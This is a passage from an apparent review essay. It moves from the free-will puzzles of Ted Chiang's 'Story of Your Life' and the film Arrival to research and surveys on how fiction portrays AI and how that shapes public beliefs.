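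Chiang assumes the strong form of the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis and then goes well beyond it by having a language let Louise know her future. Even a language that completely changed how she thinks about time would only rearrange what was already in her head. It couldn't tell her what her daughter will say in ten years. Chiang makes the jump easier to accept by starting from familiar experiences. Louise once dreamed in Russian after a summer of immersion, and a friend whose parents were deaf often thought in sign language. Chiang also limits the change, since Louise's mind took shape in human languages and she still mostly lives from one moment to the next.

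Chiang is cautious about how well anyone can understand another kind of mind. He told Onyebuchi that a writer can't accurately convey non-human thinking, although "Story of Your Life" tries to some extent to evoke it. In an interview published as *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025), a listener asked him about using AI to decipher animal communication, and he was similarly doubtful. He said better acoustic analysis of whale song wouldn't be enough, because people would first need some sense of what it is to be a whale. Louise has some common ground with the heptapods, since she can point at a chair and watch one of them eat.

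### The Book of Ages

If Louise remembers the future, it is hard to see why she can't change it. She considers the problem through a fable. A woman finds the Book of Ages, which records every past and future event, and reads that later that day she will bet a hundred dollars on a horse and win twenty times as much. Being contrary, she decides not to bet.

The fable assumes that the book is always right, that the woman can read what it says about her, and that she is free and inclined to do the opposite. These assumptions can't all be true. Louise thinks most people would conclude that no such book could exist, or at least that nobody could read it. She also considers the possibility that knowing the future changes a person, so that she feels obliged to do exactly what she knows she will do. The woman would then place the bet, although nothing forced her to.

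Chiang shows what this might feel like as Louise and Gary shop for dinner in a gourmet market. Louise sees a wooden salad bowl and remembers that her daughter, at three, will pull it down on her own head and need a stitch. She buys it anyway, and doing so feels as urgent to her as lunging to catch the bowl when it falls, rather than forced. She later concludes that freedom is real for a mind that experiences events in sequence, but that neither freedom nor coercion means anything for a mind that sees everything at once. She compares the two views to the drawing that can look like either a young woman or an old one, but never both at once.

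Chiang is a compatibilist who thinks people can have free will even if earlier events determine everything they do. On this view, people act freely when they do what they want for their own reasons, even if someone could have predicted it. He told Erickson that the most meaningful kind of free will requires determinism. In a 2002 interview that Gwern reprints, Chiang accepted that in one sense Louise has no choice, but said that nothing forces her to act against her will and that she is accepting the bad with the good.

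The compatibilist reading is more convincing about Louise's choice to have the child than about her buying the bowl. Plenty of parents would choose 25 years with a daughter over no daughter, even knowing how those years would end. It is much harder to see why a mother would want to buy a bowl that will injure her child, or would never warn her about a particular cliff. Chiang's answer is that Heptapod B has changed what Louise wants. But if a drug made people want whatever was going to happen to them, few would say it had left them free. The compatibilist needs some reason to think Louise's new wishes are still her own, and the novella offers only her word that they feel like her own.

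### Does Louise really see the future?

Most readers think Louise knows her future. Emory University's *Story of Your Life* (2024), a set of teaching notes for linguistics classes, describes a heptapod as already knowing everything it will ever experience. The Nation's *Ted Chiang's Sci-Fi Goes Beyond the Promise of Technology* describes Louise as living with a tragedy that hasn't happened yet.

Gwern thinks that nobody in the novella sees the future, and that the film has encouraged readers to believe otherwise. On his reading, an elderly Louise, whose daughter is already dead, has learned to think of her life as a single whole and tells it that way. His main evidence is that she never does anything that requires knowledge of the future. When her daughter, at fourteen, asks for the term for a deal in which both sides win, Louise can't remember it, then suddenly comes up with "non-zero-sum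 game". She had heard Gary use the phrase years earlier, before her daughter was born, so ordinary memory can explain what looks like a message across time.

Gwern also asks why a world full of people studying Heptapod B shows no sign of clairvoyance, and why Chiang spends pages on refraction if the language simply gives people a superpower. Louise never learns why the heptapods came or why they left. In the final scene, she is still asking whether she is heading for a minimum or a maximum of joy or pain.

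Gwern suggests that the heptapods have a different psychology from ours, not foresight. A brain can work backwards from the present, which we call remembering, or forwards, which we call predicting, and a heptapod would experience its predictions as we experience memories. He compares this with AI, where some systems learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards, while others use a model of the world to plan a whole course of action before taking the first step. He thinks the heptapods resemble the planners because they always have the entire plan in mind. If events didn't go as planned, they would have to plan again but needn't feel surprised. Similarly, a navigation app calculates a route to the airport by starting from the destination, even though the car may never get there.

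The comparison is Gwern's and does not appear in Chiang's novella. It is a good way to imagine a mind organised around goals, but it fits the text badly as an account of what happens to Louise. She says that her new memories run up to her own death. She knows at the last exchange of gifts that it will be the last, though Gwern denies that she knows this, and she hears the colonel say exactly what she expected. To explain these passages, Gwern has to suppose that the older Louise is confusing what she knew then with what she knows now.

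Some of his puzzles also have simpler answers. If Louise knows the future only through her own later memories, she can't know anything she will never find out, including why the heptapods left. And someone could know every event of her own life and still wonder whether it had been happy.

But Gwern is right that Louise's knowledge of the future changes nothing. Chiang said in a 2019 interview that, in a sense, the story belongs with time-travel stories set on a single fixed timeline. He had written in his notes that he wanted to show how a person responds to the inevitable. Louise's position is therefore an extreme version of every parent's, since all parents know that their children will die and hope not to be there when it happens.

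### What the film changed

Mulcahey describes the novella as cerebral, with "minimal conflict and a dead child at its center", and the screenwriter Eric Heisserer needed more than seven years to get it to the screen. He and Villeneuve added a political crisis. Heisserer (2016) explains in *How I Wrote Arrival (and What I Learned Doing It)* that twelve ships land in different countries, whose scientists cooperate until each government discovers how easy it is to misinterpret an alien language or teach a human one badly. The heptapods offer humanity a word that may mean "weapon" or "tool", and China prepares to attack. Louise suspects that the Chinese team has been teaching the heptapods through a game, so they express everything in terms of winning and losing.

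The war doesn't happen, because Louise remembers a reception that is still many months away. There the Chinese general, Shang, shows her his private telephone number and tells her his wife's dying words. She rings him in the present and repeats the words, and he calls off the attack. At the reception he thanks her for the call. The events still form a single consistent timeline, but knowledge of the future causes an event, which it never does in the novella, so Gwern's interpretation can't apply to the film.

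In the film, the heptapods also have a motive: they give humanity their language because they will need its help in three thousand years. In the novella they say only that they have come "to see" or "to observe". *Ted Chiang's Asian American Amusement at Alien Arrival* (2020), an article in a religious studies journal, calls this addition self-congratulatory because it makes humans the saviours of a more advanced species. The article treats the novella as a kind of comedy, an ideal version of a colonial encounter in which the newcomers talk, exchange gifts and go home. This reading leaves out much of the daughter's story, but it captures how little the novella's aliens want from anyone.

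The film's additions raise the question of whether rival governments can share what they know while each fears that the others will use it first. Chiang hardly touches this question. His officials are suspicious too, but they do no worse than annoy the scientists. Heisserer was interested in tribalism and fear of the "other", and he connected these themes with the real world when he spoke to LAist. The film handles this well, and Louise's patient teaching of simple words matters more when a wrong translation could start a war.

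The film leaves out Fermat's principle, so the physicist, now called Ian, has much less to do, and the heptapods' language is the only explanation for how Louise comes to know the future. Without the two equivalent ways of describing a ray of light, the audience has no reason to think that the heptapods see the same world differently, and Louise appears simply to have gained a power.

Villeneuve replaces Chiang's unusual verb tenses with a misleading order of scenes. The film opens with the daughter's birth, childhood and death, and viewers assume these events are in Louise's past because such scenes usually are in films. They learn late on that all of it is still to come. Chiang's readers can see from the first page that the tenses are wrong, whereas the film's viewers have to discover that they had taken the order of events for granted.

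The film's trick works only if the daughter dies young. *Arrival Is a Movie About Movies (Not Language)*, in The Millions, points out that if she had lived to 25, Amy Adams, who plays Louise, would have had to look much older in those scenes and given the secret away. So the girl dies of an illness instead of the novella's climbing accident, which also changes the moral problem. A mother could prevent a climbing accident with a warning, but an incurable illness leaves her only the choice of whether to have the child. That makes the film's Louise easier to sympathise with, although Gwern objects that someone who can consult the future might look there for a cure. The film also adds a wrong against Ian, because Louise tells him what she knows only after their daughter is born. He leaves her because he thinks she made the wrong choice. In the novella she never tells Gary, since people who know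 the future don't talk about it.

The film's version of the daughter's death has started to replace Chiang's in people's memories. The Nation's summary of the novella gives her a terminal illness. Gwern tested a similar case in 2018 by asking 150 Americans what colour Dorothy's magic slippers are in the book of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. Of the 59 who named a colour, 36 chose the film's ruby and nine correctly said silver. A reader who expects an illness in "Story of Your Life" may never ask why Louise doesn't keep her daughter away from the cliff.

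## Which stories about AI circulate, and which futures do they help people imagine?

Stories about AI spread unevenly. Many people who have never watched *The Terminator* know roughly what happens in it, but few people who don't read science fiction could describe a novel in which machines govern well. There is a similar gap between *Arrival* and the Ted Chiang story it adapts, "Story of Your Life". The film reached far more people, which is probably why its version of the daughter's death is displacing Chiang's.

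### Bodies, extremes and missing narrators

In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, held four workshops on how people portray AI. More than 150 people attended, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. The resulting Royal Society report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, covers portrayals in the English-speaking West. It highlights three features of these portrayals: human-like bodies, extreme outcomes, and a narrow range of authors and characters. The report summarises the workshop discussions, so it offers informed opinion and well-chosen examples but no count of works.

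Like Homer's golden handmaids, most intelligent machines in later stories have bodies. One reason is that people in the West tend to think of humans as the most intelligent animals, so they give any other intelligent being, whether an angel or a machine, a human shape. Fictional machines also often do human jobs, as the robot C-3PO does when he translates in *Star Wars*. Films need actors too, and viewers sympathise easily with the robots in the television series *Westworld* because humans play them.

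There are exceptions. Forster's Machine has no body, and the computer in Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* can adopt male or female personalities. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, vast artificial Minds run a civilisation kindly. The Royal Society also mentions Chiang's digients, whose bodies resemble animals.

In the best-known stories, AI either frees everyone from illness and work or destroys them. This is partly because studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes, as the director Lana Wachowski has complained. A sixth *Terminator* film was due in 2019, 35 years after the first. News editors in a hurry also choose familiar pictures, and many British outlets illustrated articles about AI safety with the Terminator.

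In 2018 the Royal Society objected that stories about AI dealt with technology that was decades or even centuries away. That objection is now out of date, at least for machines that can hold a conversation. The Society also worried that humanoid robots draw attention away from biased decisions and lost privacy. This concern has held up better because those problems are still hard to show on film.

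The workshops also discussed who gets to tell the stories. Women and people of colour have had less access to training, money and influential platforms, so they have written fewer of the famous stories. They also appear less often as heroes. Stock pictures of robots tend to show a white plastic man with Caucasian features. The report suggests that the fear of a cleverer machine taking over may reflect colonial history, since colonisers justified their rule by claiming to be more intelligent than the people they ruled. This idea is hard to test, but it fits Čapek's robots, whose owners manufacture them for forced labour.

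### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who both worked on the project, looked for a pattern in extreme portrayals of AI. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) draws on 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear. A single story can contain both a hope and its matching fear, as these four stories do.

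| Hope | Fear | A story with both |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | In *RoboCop* (1987), a company rebuilds a murdered policeman as a machine, and he has to rediscover who he was. |
| Ease: a life without work | Obsolescence: becoming unnecessary | In *WALL-E* (2008), machines do everything for the passengers of a spaceship, who can hardly walk any more. |
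| Gratification: having one's desires met | Alienation: people no longer needing each other | In E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), Nathanael neglects his fiancée for Olimpia, a perfect listener who turns out to be clockwork. |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turning on their owners | In *The Terminator* (1984), the network that the American military built for its defence attacks humanity. |

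Cave, Coughlan and Dihal explain in *Scary Robots* (2019) that hopes for AI build on one another. People who expected to live for centuries would want to be free of drudgery. They would then want something enjoyable to do with their time, and finally the power to protect their pleasant life.

Cave and Dihal argue that each hope turns into its fear when people lose control. Their earlier article, *The automaton chronicles* (2018), traces the problem to a contradiction in what people want. A perfect servant or soldier needs a mind of its own, preferably better than ours, but we also want it to keep taking orders. They describe the ideal as "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". Hephaestus avoided this problem only because Homer gave the handmaids no wishes.

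Control explains the fear of an uprising much better than the fear of alienation. Olimpia never disobeys Nathanael, and the problem is that she suits him too well. The categories also overlap. When Cave and colleagues turned them into survey questions, their description of obsolescence accidentally covered friendship as well as jobs. The scheme is a good checklist of what people want and dread from AI, but it doesn't show which categories audiences encounter most often.

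### Counting the robots

In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (2021), Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran counted the robots in 134 films, chosen mostly for their popularity at the time. They found 108, counting a robot that returned in sequels only once. They defined a robot as any artificial being that senses and acts through technology, real or invented. This definition includes Samantha, the operating system in *Her*, but excludes Pinocchio, who moves by magic.

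Of the 108 robots, 74 are humanoid, which supports what the Royal Society's experts said about bodies. Sixty-three of those show metal at some point, even if they usually wear artificial skin, whereas most real social robots of the time had plastic shells. Robots that care for or entertain people are more likely to be soft, like Baymax, the inflatable nurse in *Big Hero 6*.

Servants and soldiers make up 47 per cent of the robots. Another 15 per cent start out as servants but leave that role during the story. The categories describe a robot's job, not whether it is good or bad, so the soldiers include both the T-1000, which hunts a boy in *Terminator 2*, and Chappie, a gentle police robot who learns to paint.

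Saffari and colleagues judged that 68 of the 74 humanoids could interact with people at an almost human level. They thought audiences might expect the same of real robots, but said only a survey could confirm this. In 2021 this ability looked like the films' greatest exaggeration. Language models have since closed much of the gap between film and reality in conversation, though film robots also walk, gesture and read faces.

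The sample reflects what recent audiences watch better than the history of the genre, since about a third of the films were less than five years old and fewer than 6 per cent dated from before 1980. The researchers also relied on their own classification of the robots, and whether a robot is "almost human" is a matter of judgement.

A Japanese team looked at what fictional AIs can do as well as how they look. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, worked with science fiction experts and used a computational analysis to find recurring types. Wright (2022), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes four:

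- Human-type AI looks like a person, speaks well, learns from its surroundings and takes an independent place in society. It is the most common type, and usually a metaphor for human beings.
- Machine-type AI has little consciousness and hardly learns, and its inability to adapt often harms the people who rely on it.
- Buddy-type AI helps someone with a task or extends what they can think, generally without a body.
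- Infrastructure-type AI manages buildings and other facilities, and links human decisions with automatic ones.

A chatbot that plans someone's holiday is close to the buddy type, although it talks as fluently as the human type. The most common AI in fiction is therefore a poor guide to the AI most people now use. According to Wright, Osawa and colleagues expected the buddy and infrastructure types to become more important in pictures of the future, partly because a human-like design can turn people against a machine.

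### Ava and Doraemon

Machines with human bodies usually have a gender too. About half of the robots that Saffari and colleagues examined are male only, and twelve appear in both genders. None of the robots that assist space crews is female. The Royal Society is more concerned with exaggeration, such as the Terminator's muscles and the conventional beauty of Ava, the robot in Alex Garland's *Ex Machina*. Ava's maker chooses a man with no expert knowledge to judge whether she has human-like intelligence, and chooses him because he will find her attractive. The Royal Society treats this as a harmful stereotype. But Garland makes the selection part of a deception, so viewers can also see the film as an attack on the men who designed the test.

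Unlike in many stories about AI, the AI researcher in Lynn Hershman Leeson's film *Conceiving Ada* (1997) is a woman, and the AI takes the form of a dog and a bird. The film is also far less well known than those stories.

Japan is the usual contrast to Hollywood. The Royal Society's announcement *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) sets the Terminator beside Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat. Japanese stories also usually give AI a body, but they present it more often as a friend or a tool than as a servant. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, was the friendly hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. Tetsujin-28, from another 1950s comic, is a giant robot with no will of its own, operated by remote control. It can't revolt, so its danger depends on who holds the controls. Chiang made the same point by imagining an AI that obeyed ExxonMobil.

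Western suspicion of such machines may have old roots. Cave and Dihal write that western Europe lost the craft of building automata for about a thousand years after Greek influence declined, while Byzantine and Arab engineers preserved it. Around 850, for example, the Banu Musa brothers, in what is now Iraq, described a water-powered organ in their *Book of Ingenious Devices*. Europeans came to associate these machines with foreigners and infidels, and medieval stories about a bronze head that could answer any question tended to end with the head being smashed.

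A handful of famous characters can't represent a whole country's fiction, and the Royal Society itself called for proper comparisons. Stories with friendly robots can still contain prejudice. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, whom Wright mentions, argued that the Japanese government's vision of a future with AI drew on sexist ideas from science fiction. Hollywood's influence also reaches well beyond English-speaking countries. In interviews about AI for *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), students in Hungary mentioned many American films but no Hungarian works.

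### "Strong" and "weak" stories

Vicsek and Pinter use a distinction from the media scholars Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, who call stories about AI "strong" or "weak" according to the kind of AI they depict. Strong narratives concern general AI, superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) or a war between people and machines. Weak narratives concern systems already in use and their effects, such as a program that unfairly rejects job applicants.

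Bory and his co-authors argue that strong narratives circulate far more widely than weak ones, and that this risks drawing attention and money away from the problems that existing systems cause. The argument holds only if worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another, which may not be true. People who had worked in nuclear power said at the Royal Society's workshops that frightening stories had partly helped their field by encouraging engineers to take safety seriously from early on.

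The line between strong and weak narratives also shifts over time. When *Her* came out in 2013, a computer voice that could keep a lonely man company all evening belonged to the far future. Today the first half of the film is close to a weak narrative, and only the later part, where the operating systems outgrow their users, is still a strong one.

### The stories that experts miss

Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, asked 25 scholars from computing, the social sciences, literature and other fields which stories about AI dominate and which are missing. They held the interviews online in the summer of 2020. The scholars complained that public discussion swings between AI as a threat and AI as a cure for everything. One scientist divided Hollywood's AI stories into the Pinocchio type, where a machine wants to be human, and the Terminator type, and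 said both were really about people. The same scientist tested any story about AI by replacing "AI" with "software" and seeing whether it still made sense.

Most of the stories they felt were missing were about ordinary life. One scholar pointed out that AI does much of its useful work in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, where neither writers nor the public spend much time. Others wanted to hear more about AI in art, teaching, care for the elderly and the fight against discrimination. One participant, who couldn't see well enough to drive, longed for self-driving cars, while their partner hated the idea. A writer could turn that disagreement into a good domestic story without settling who is right.

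The phrase "story crisis" came from one interviewee, and Chubb and colleagues doubt that "crisis" is the best word for something so long-standing. They blame the shortage largely on who tells the stories and why. Technology companies want to sell products. Newspapers and film studios want attention, and modest improvements, such as better postal sorting, don't attract it.

The study shows what scholars think about AI stories, but nobody in it checked which stories exist. Some of the supposedly missing stories have been written, though they are largely absent from general conversation. For example, Chiang's novella about the digients deals with customer support, software upgrades and unpaid care, and would easily pass the "software" test.

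The experts' knowledge of AI is also out of date. One dismissed the idea that AI could substitute for people as "absolute nonsense", because each system could do only narrow tasks. Large language models can now do a wide range of tasks. More than half of the interviewees wanted hopeful stories about AI and creativity, but within five years some students in Budapest were worried that AI was taking over the arts.

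### Sixty students in Budapest

Lilla Vicsek and Robert Pinter, of Corvinus University of Budapest, wanted to know what futures people can imagine with the stories they have. They interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23, half of them between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. To get the views of lay people, they excluded anyone studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or working in IT. Only 15 of the 60 liked science fiction.

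The interviewers asked each student to describe a negative and a positive long-term future with AI and robots, whether or not it was likely, and separately asked what the student thought would happen. A student who described robots hunting the last survivors may therefore have been imagining a negative future, as asked, without expecting it. Much of the earlier research had examined whether science fiction makes people afraid, which is a different question from what it enables them to picture.

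The students easily imagined bad futures. One young man described a world in flames and a civil war between humans and robots, followed by a robot dictatorship with people living in small settlements. He said he had probably got it from a film whose title he didn't know. Others spoke of people losing their purpose, as in *WALL-E*. Another student, when asked for a distant negative future, just answered, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students at some point used a film as shorthand in this way and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest.

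Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. A mention is weak evidence of influence, since someone may name *The Terminator* because it's the quickest way to be understood. Stronger evidence is that the students took whole plots from films, as well as titles.

The good futures were less detailed. One student imagined only better healthcare and education and more security in every country. Many imagined robots that would wash the dishes, cook and clean, or a house that obeyed spoken commands. In Cave and Dihal's terms, they hoped above all for ease. Some gave more detail, often by extending what AI could already do, but they usually described a society much like the present one, with fewer chores.

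Very few students could name a hopeful work. The explicit references were to *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, and the last two are strange choices. In *Elysium*, machines can cure any disease, but only for the rich, who live on a space station above a ruined Earth. In *Her*, the hero loses Samantha when she and the other operating systems leave. Vicsek and Pinter note that students sometimes used the idyllic scenes that come before the trouble starts in unhappy films, which may explain these choices.

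Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap, meaning that people find it easier to describe bad AI futures than good ones. More than half of the students said they found the negative future easier. A smaller group said the opposite, but their reasons sometimes sounded like wishful thinking. One said he found the good future easier to imagine because he wanted it to happen.

### Vivid futures that few expect

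The students generally did not expect the futures they had described. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and only six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought films contained some truth, which one student said they "terribly amplified". Although the students found disasters easier to imagine, they thought mild good futures, with robots helping around the house, were much more achievable than a war with machines.

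Many students said that disasters like those in the films might happen, but in 100 to 200 years, beyond the 50 to 100 years the interviewers had asked about. Vicsek and Pinter cite psychological research suggesting that people are less motivated to act on threats that seem distant. They worry that the most vivid dangers, such as an uprising, seem too remote to act on, while there are no comparable stories about bias, job losses and misinformation. In the terms of Bory and his co-authors, the students had strong narratives about bad outcomes in the distant future and weak narratives about good outcomes close to the present. The interviews can't show whether these views affect what anyone does. AI has also improved so much since early 2025 that students might now expect the danger sooner.

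A few students found the films so one-sidedly gloomy that they came to think better of AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. They also suggest that people may dismiss a genuine concern because it sounds like the plot of a film. If they are right, a writer who wants to warn the public about machines escaping human control could make the subject harder to raise.

Some students knew what happened in films they had never watched. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," said one. Another never watched science fiction and had picked up the idea of a robot takeover from other people and from jokes on the internet. Most students could name no more than one or two titles. This makes the films' influence hard to study by asking people what they watch. People who learn a story this way get only the outline, without details such as Clarke's explanation of HAL's breakdown.

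### After ChatGPT

In the first round of interviews, many students had no experience of advanced AI, so films were often their main source of ideas. Some had used digital assistants such as Siri but didn't think of them as real AI. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they drew more on that experience. They talked more about misinformation, unemployment and whether automated decisions are fair. In the first round, students often assumed that machines would not produce real art for a long time, if ever. That assumption had largely disappeared by the second.

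Some students thought that a fluent chatbot made the films look more plausible, while others thought that using one had shown how much the films exaggerated. Daily use gave students more material for hopeful futures, but the imagination gap remained, and they mostly imagined a more convenient version of today. Because Vicsek and Pinter compared two different groups, some of the change may also have come from differences between the students or from the news of those years.

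A 2008 study of UK focus groups by Hughes and Kitzinger, which Vicsek and Pinter discuss, also found that people can use a story without believing it. When participants talked about emerging technologies, they used science fiction mainly as an illustration or metaphor, and seldom as a source of facts. Kitzinger later argued, from research on biotechnology, that most people can tell that a film is fiction, and that a frightening film doesn't necessarily turn them against the technology.

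The Budapest students' responses mostly support Kitzinger's view on belief. Vicsek and Pinter add that someone can reject a film as a forecast and still have no other future to describe. Hughes and Kitzinger's participants used a story's title as a convenient label for a worry, while the students also relied on films for the order of events and the roles that people and machines would play. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025, likewise describes science fiction as a frame of reference whose effect on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context. Surveys and experiments on belief measure that effect better than interviews do.

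The sixty students all attended universities in one capital city, so they don't represent the public. They were young, educated and probably less afraid of AI than older people, though they may also have grown up with more dystopian stories. Vicsek and Pinter accept that the figures can't be generalised statistically. They think the pattern may extend further because the same themes kept coming up, but this repetition only shows that the students resembled one another.

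### Why are the good futures so thin?

Vicsek and Pinter blame a shortage of fictional examples. The students had seen or heard about dozens of robot wars, but hardly any attractive societies with AI. One student suggested that a world where everyone is happy has less potential for drama. The Royal Society's experts had similarly said that a story in which nothing goes wrong is dull, and Heinlein would not have counted such a story as science fiction. Banks avoided this problem by setting many of his plots at the edges of the Culture, where it meets less pleasant civilisations, but none of the students' hopeful references was to his work.

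The interviews can't rule out another explanation, that a disaster may be easier to describe than a good society, whatever people have watched. A war can be described in a few sentences, but describing a good society means explaining who works, who owns the machines and who settles disputes. Vicsek and Pinter could have tested this by also asking for good and bad futures of something with few famous films, such as farming. A similar gap there would have suggested that science fiction was not the main cause. Another test would be to give some people a hopeful story first and see whether the futures they described became more detailed.

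Those who agree that some stories are missing still disagree about which ones to write. Chubb and colleagues want realistic stories about what AI does now. Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious stories about societies that differ from ours in more than their technology, and they support projects to write hopeful futures. The Budapest interviews support the second request, because the students could already imagine futures that extend the present. But someone has to decide what a good future is, and Vicsek and Pinter warn that technology companies or wealthy countries could present their own interests as everyone's. Bellamy's readers faced the same question in 1888, because his ideal Boston required every citizen to serve in an industrial army.

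## Does science fiction change what the public believes about AI?

Most of the students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed in Budapest could describe a war with robots, but few expected one, so the interviews don't settle whether science fiction changes beliefs. To investigate this, researchers have compared people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little, and have run experiments in which only some participants get a story. They have found little sign that science fiction affects what the public as a whole believes about AI, but some sign that it affects what keen viewers believe.

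### How a story might change a belief

One explanation is narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. According to *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, scholars since Aristotle had tended to contrast stories with arguments, and Gerrig's theory of transportation helped persuade them that stories can change minds too. Someone caught up in the chase in *The Terminator* is unlikely to stop and ask why a defence network would want anything. To show that absorption changes beliefs about AI, researchers would have to randomly assign people to more or less absorbing versions of the same story and find a bigger change in beliefs among those given the more absorbing one.

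Repeated exposure to science fiction might change beliefs more slowly. Thirty years of films about murderous computers may make such computers seem normal, even if a single film has no effect. Experimenters can't control what people watch throughout childhood, so the best available evidence would come from following the same people for years and recording what they watch.

Films also provide examples that are easy to recall, and people tend to judge a danger partly by how readily an example comes to mind. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports that when New York City's police acquired robot dogs in 2020, many residents thought of "Metalhead", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which very similar machines hunt people. City councillors mentioned the resemblance when they attacked the decision,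 and the contract ended in April 2021. The residents might have objected anyway. A proper test would compare the answers of people who had been reminded of a film with those of people who had the same viewing habits but had not been reminded.

### People who find the films realistic

In spring 2020, Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States, chosen to match the population in age, education and gender. When the researchers asked for one word to describe AI, 37 per cent gave "robot", "android" or something similar. Another 11 per cent named a future technology, often a fictional character such as HAL. From a list of things AI can do, 624 people ticked replacing human jobs, 228 ticked taking over the world and 87 ticked feeling emotion.

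More than half of the respondents thought *Her* and *Black Mirror* portrayed AI realistically, and 35 per cent said the same of the *Terminator* films. Nader and colleagues then compared the 455 people who thought entertainment in general portrayed AI realistically with the 175 who disagreed. Their published counts give these percentages:

| Belief about real AI | Thought screen AI realistic | Thought it unrealistic |
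|---|---|---|
| I could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

The percentages for relationships and optimism leave out people who gave a neutral answer.

The largest difference is over relationships. Nader and colleagues report that people who found screen AI realistic were nearly four times more likely to imagine one. That figure is a ratio of odds (153 to 208 against 23 to 126). The percentages differ by a factor of less than three, which is still a large difference. The difference over a takeover is much smaller. The paper reports it as statistically significant, but a standard test on the takeover counts alone gives a p-value of about 0.19, meaning that if there were no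 real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The published test may also have included people who were undecided about the films.

People who found the films realistic were also more optimistic about AI and less likely to think it could take jobs or spy on people. Nader and colleagues suggest that killer robots and love affairs make better films than unemployment and privacy, which are subjects for the news. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world.

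### Viewing, news and conversation

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. Each time, it measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing, funding and banning AI.

Overall, the amount of science fiction people watched predicted neither their support in March nor any change in it by the autumn. The researchers did find differences when they considered viewing alongside other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the predicted autumn score was 2.89 for keen science fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who seldom or never watched it. Among those who didn't follow such news, viewing made almost no difference. Among keen viewers, those who often talked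 about technology scored lower than those who didn't, at 1.77 against 2.65.

Brewer and colleagues had predicted the result for news. They checked 114 American news stories from that period and found that 55 per cent presented AI as a source of progress, while 33 per cent presented it as dangerous or out of control. Regular readers of such news may have concluded that the menacing films exaggerated the danger. The researchers had made no prediction about conversation, but suggested afterwards that frightening films give friends more to talk about. These two combined effects and a third, between news and conversation, together accounted for less than one per cent of the variation in support.

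The survey also provides a rough check on whether easily recalled fiction shapes opinions of AI. When Brewer and colleagues asked what first came to mind about AI, 11 per cent of people mentioned science fiction, and only 35 out of 1,936 mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet, its computer network. Frequent viewers were more likely to name a work of science fiction but no more likely to mention a catastrophe. People who named a work supported AI about as much as everyone else.

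### Hopes that worry people

Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people in Britain about the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories. They asked whether people had heard of each idea, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was to come true.

| Idea | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
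| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

Of the scenarios in the survey, only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited about gratification, which the survey described as having a perfect friend who is always ready to listen. Respondents could see what might go wrong without a story about Samantha or Olimpia, or perhaps they had already absorbed such a story.

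The question about an uprising was milder than the plot of *The Terminator*. It was worded as AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", with no mention of war. Thirty per cent thought this likely and 16 per cent thought it unlikely. Forty-eight per cent of men had heard of the idea, compared with 39 per cent of women. Cave and colleagues suggest this may be because publishers and studios aimed science fiction at adolescent boys for most of its history.

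The researchers didn't ask people what they watched, so the survey can't link any belief to any film. They did ask respondents how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 156 mentioned robots and only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of those 14 named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, probably in part because of its title.

People give a very different impression when they are asked directly about films. *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (2026) surveyed 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India, and 67.5 per cent said science fiction films were a primary influence on their views of AI. The students may have been right, but most people can't reliably tell where an opinion came from, and asking about films encourages them to credit films.

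### Which came first?

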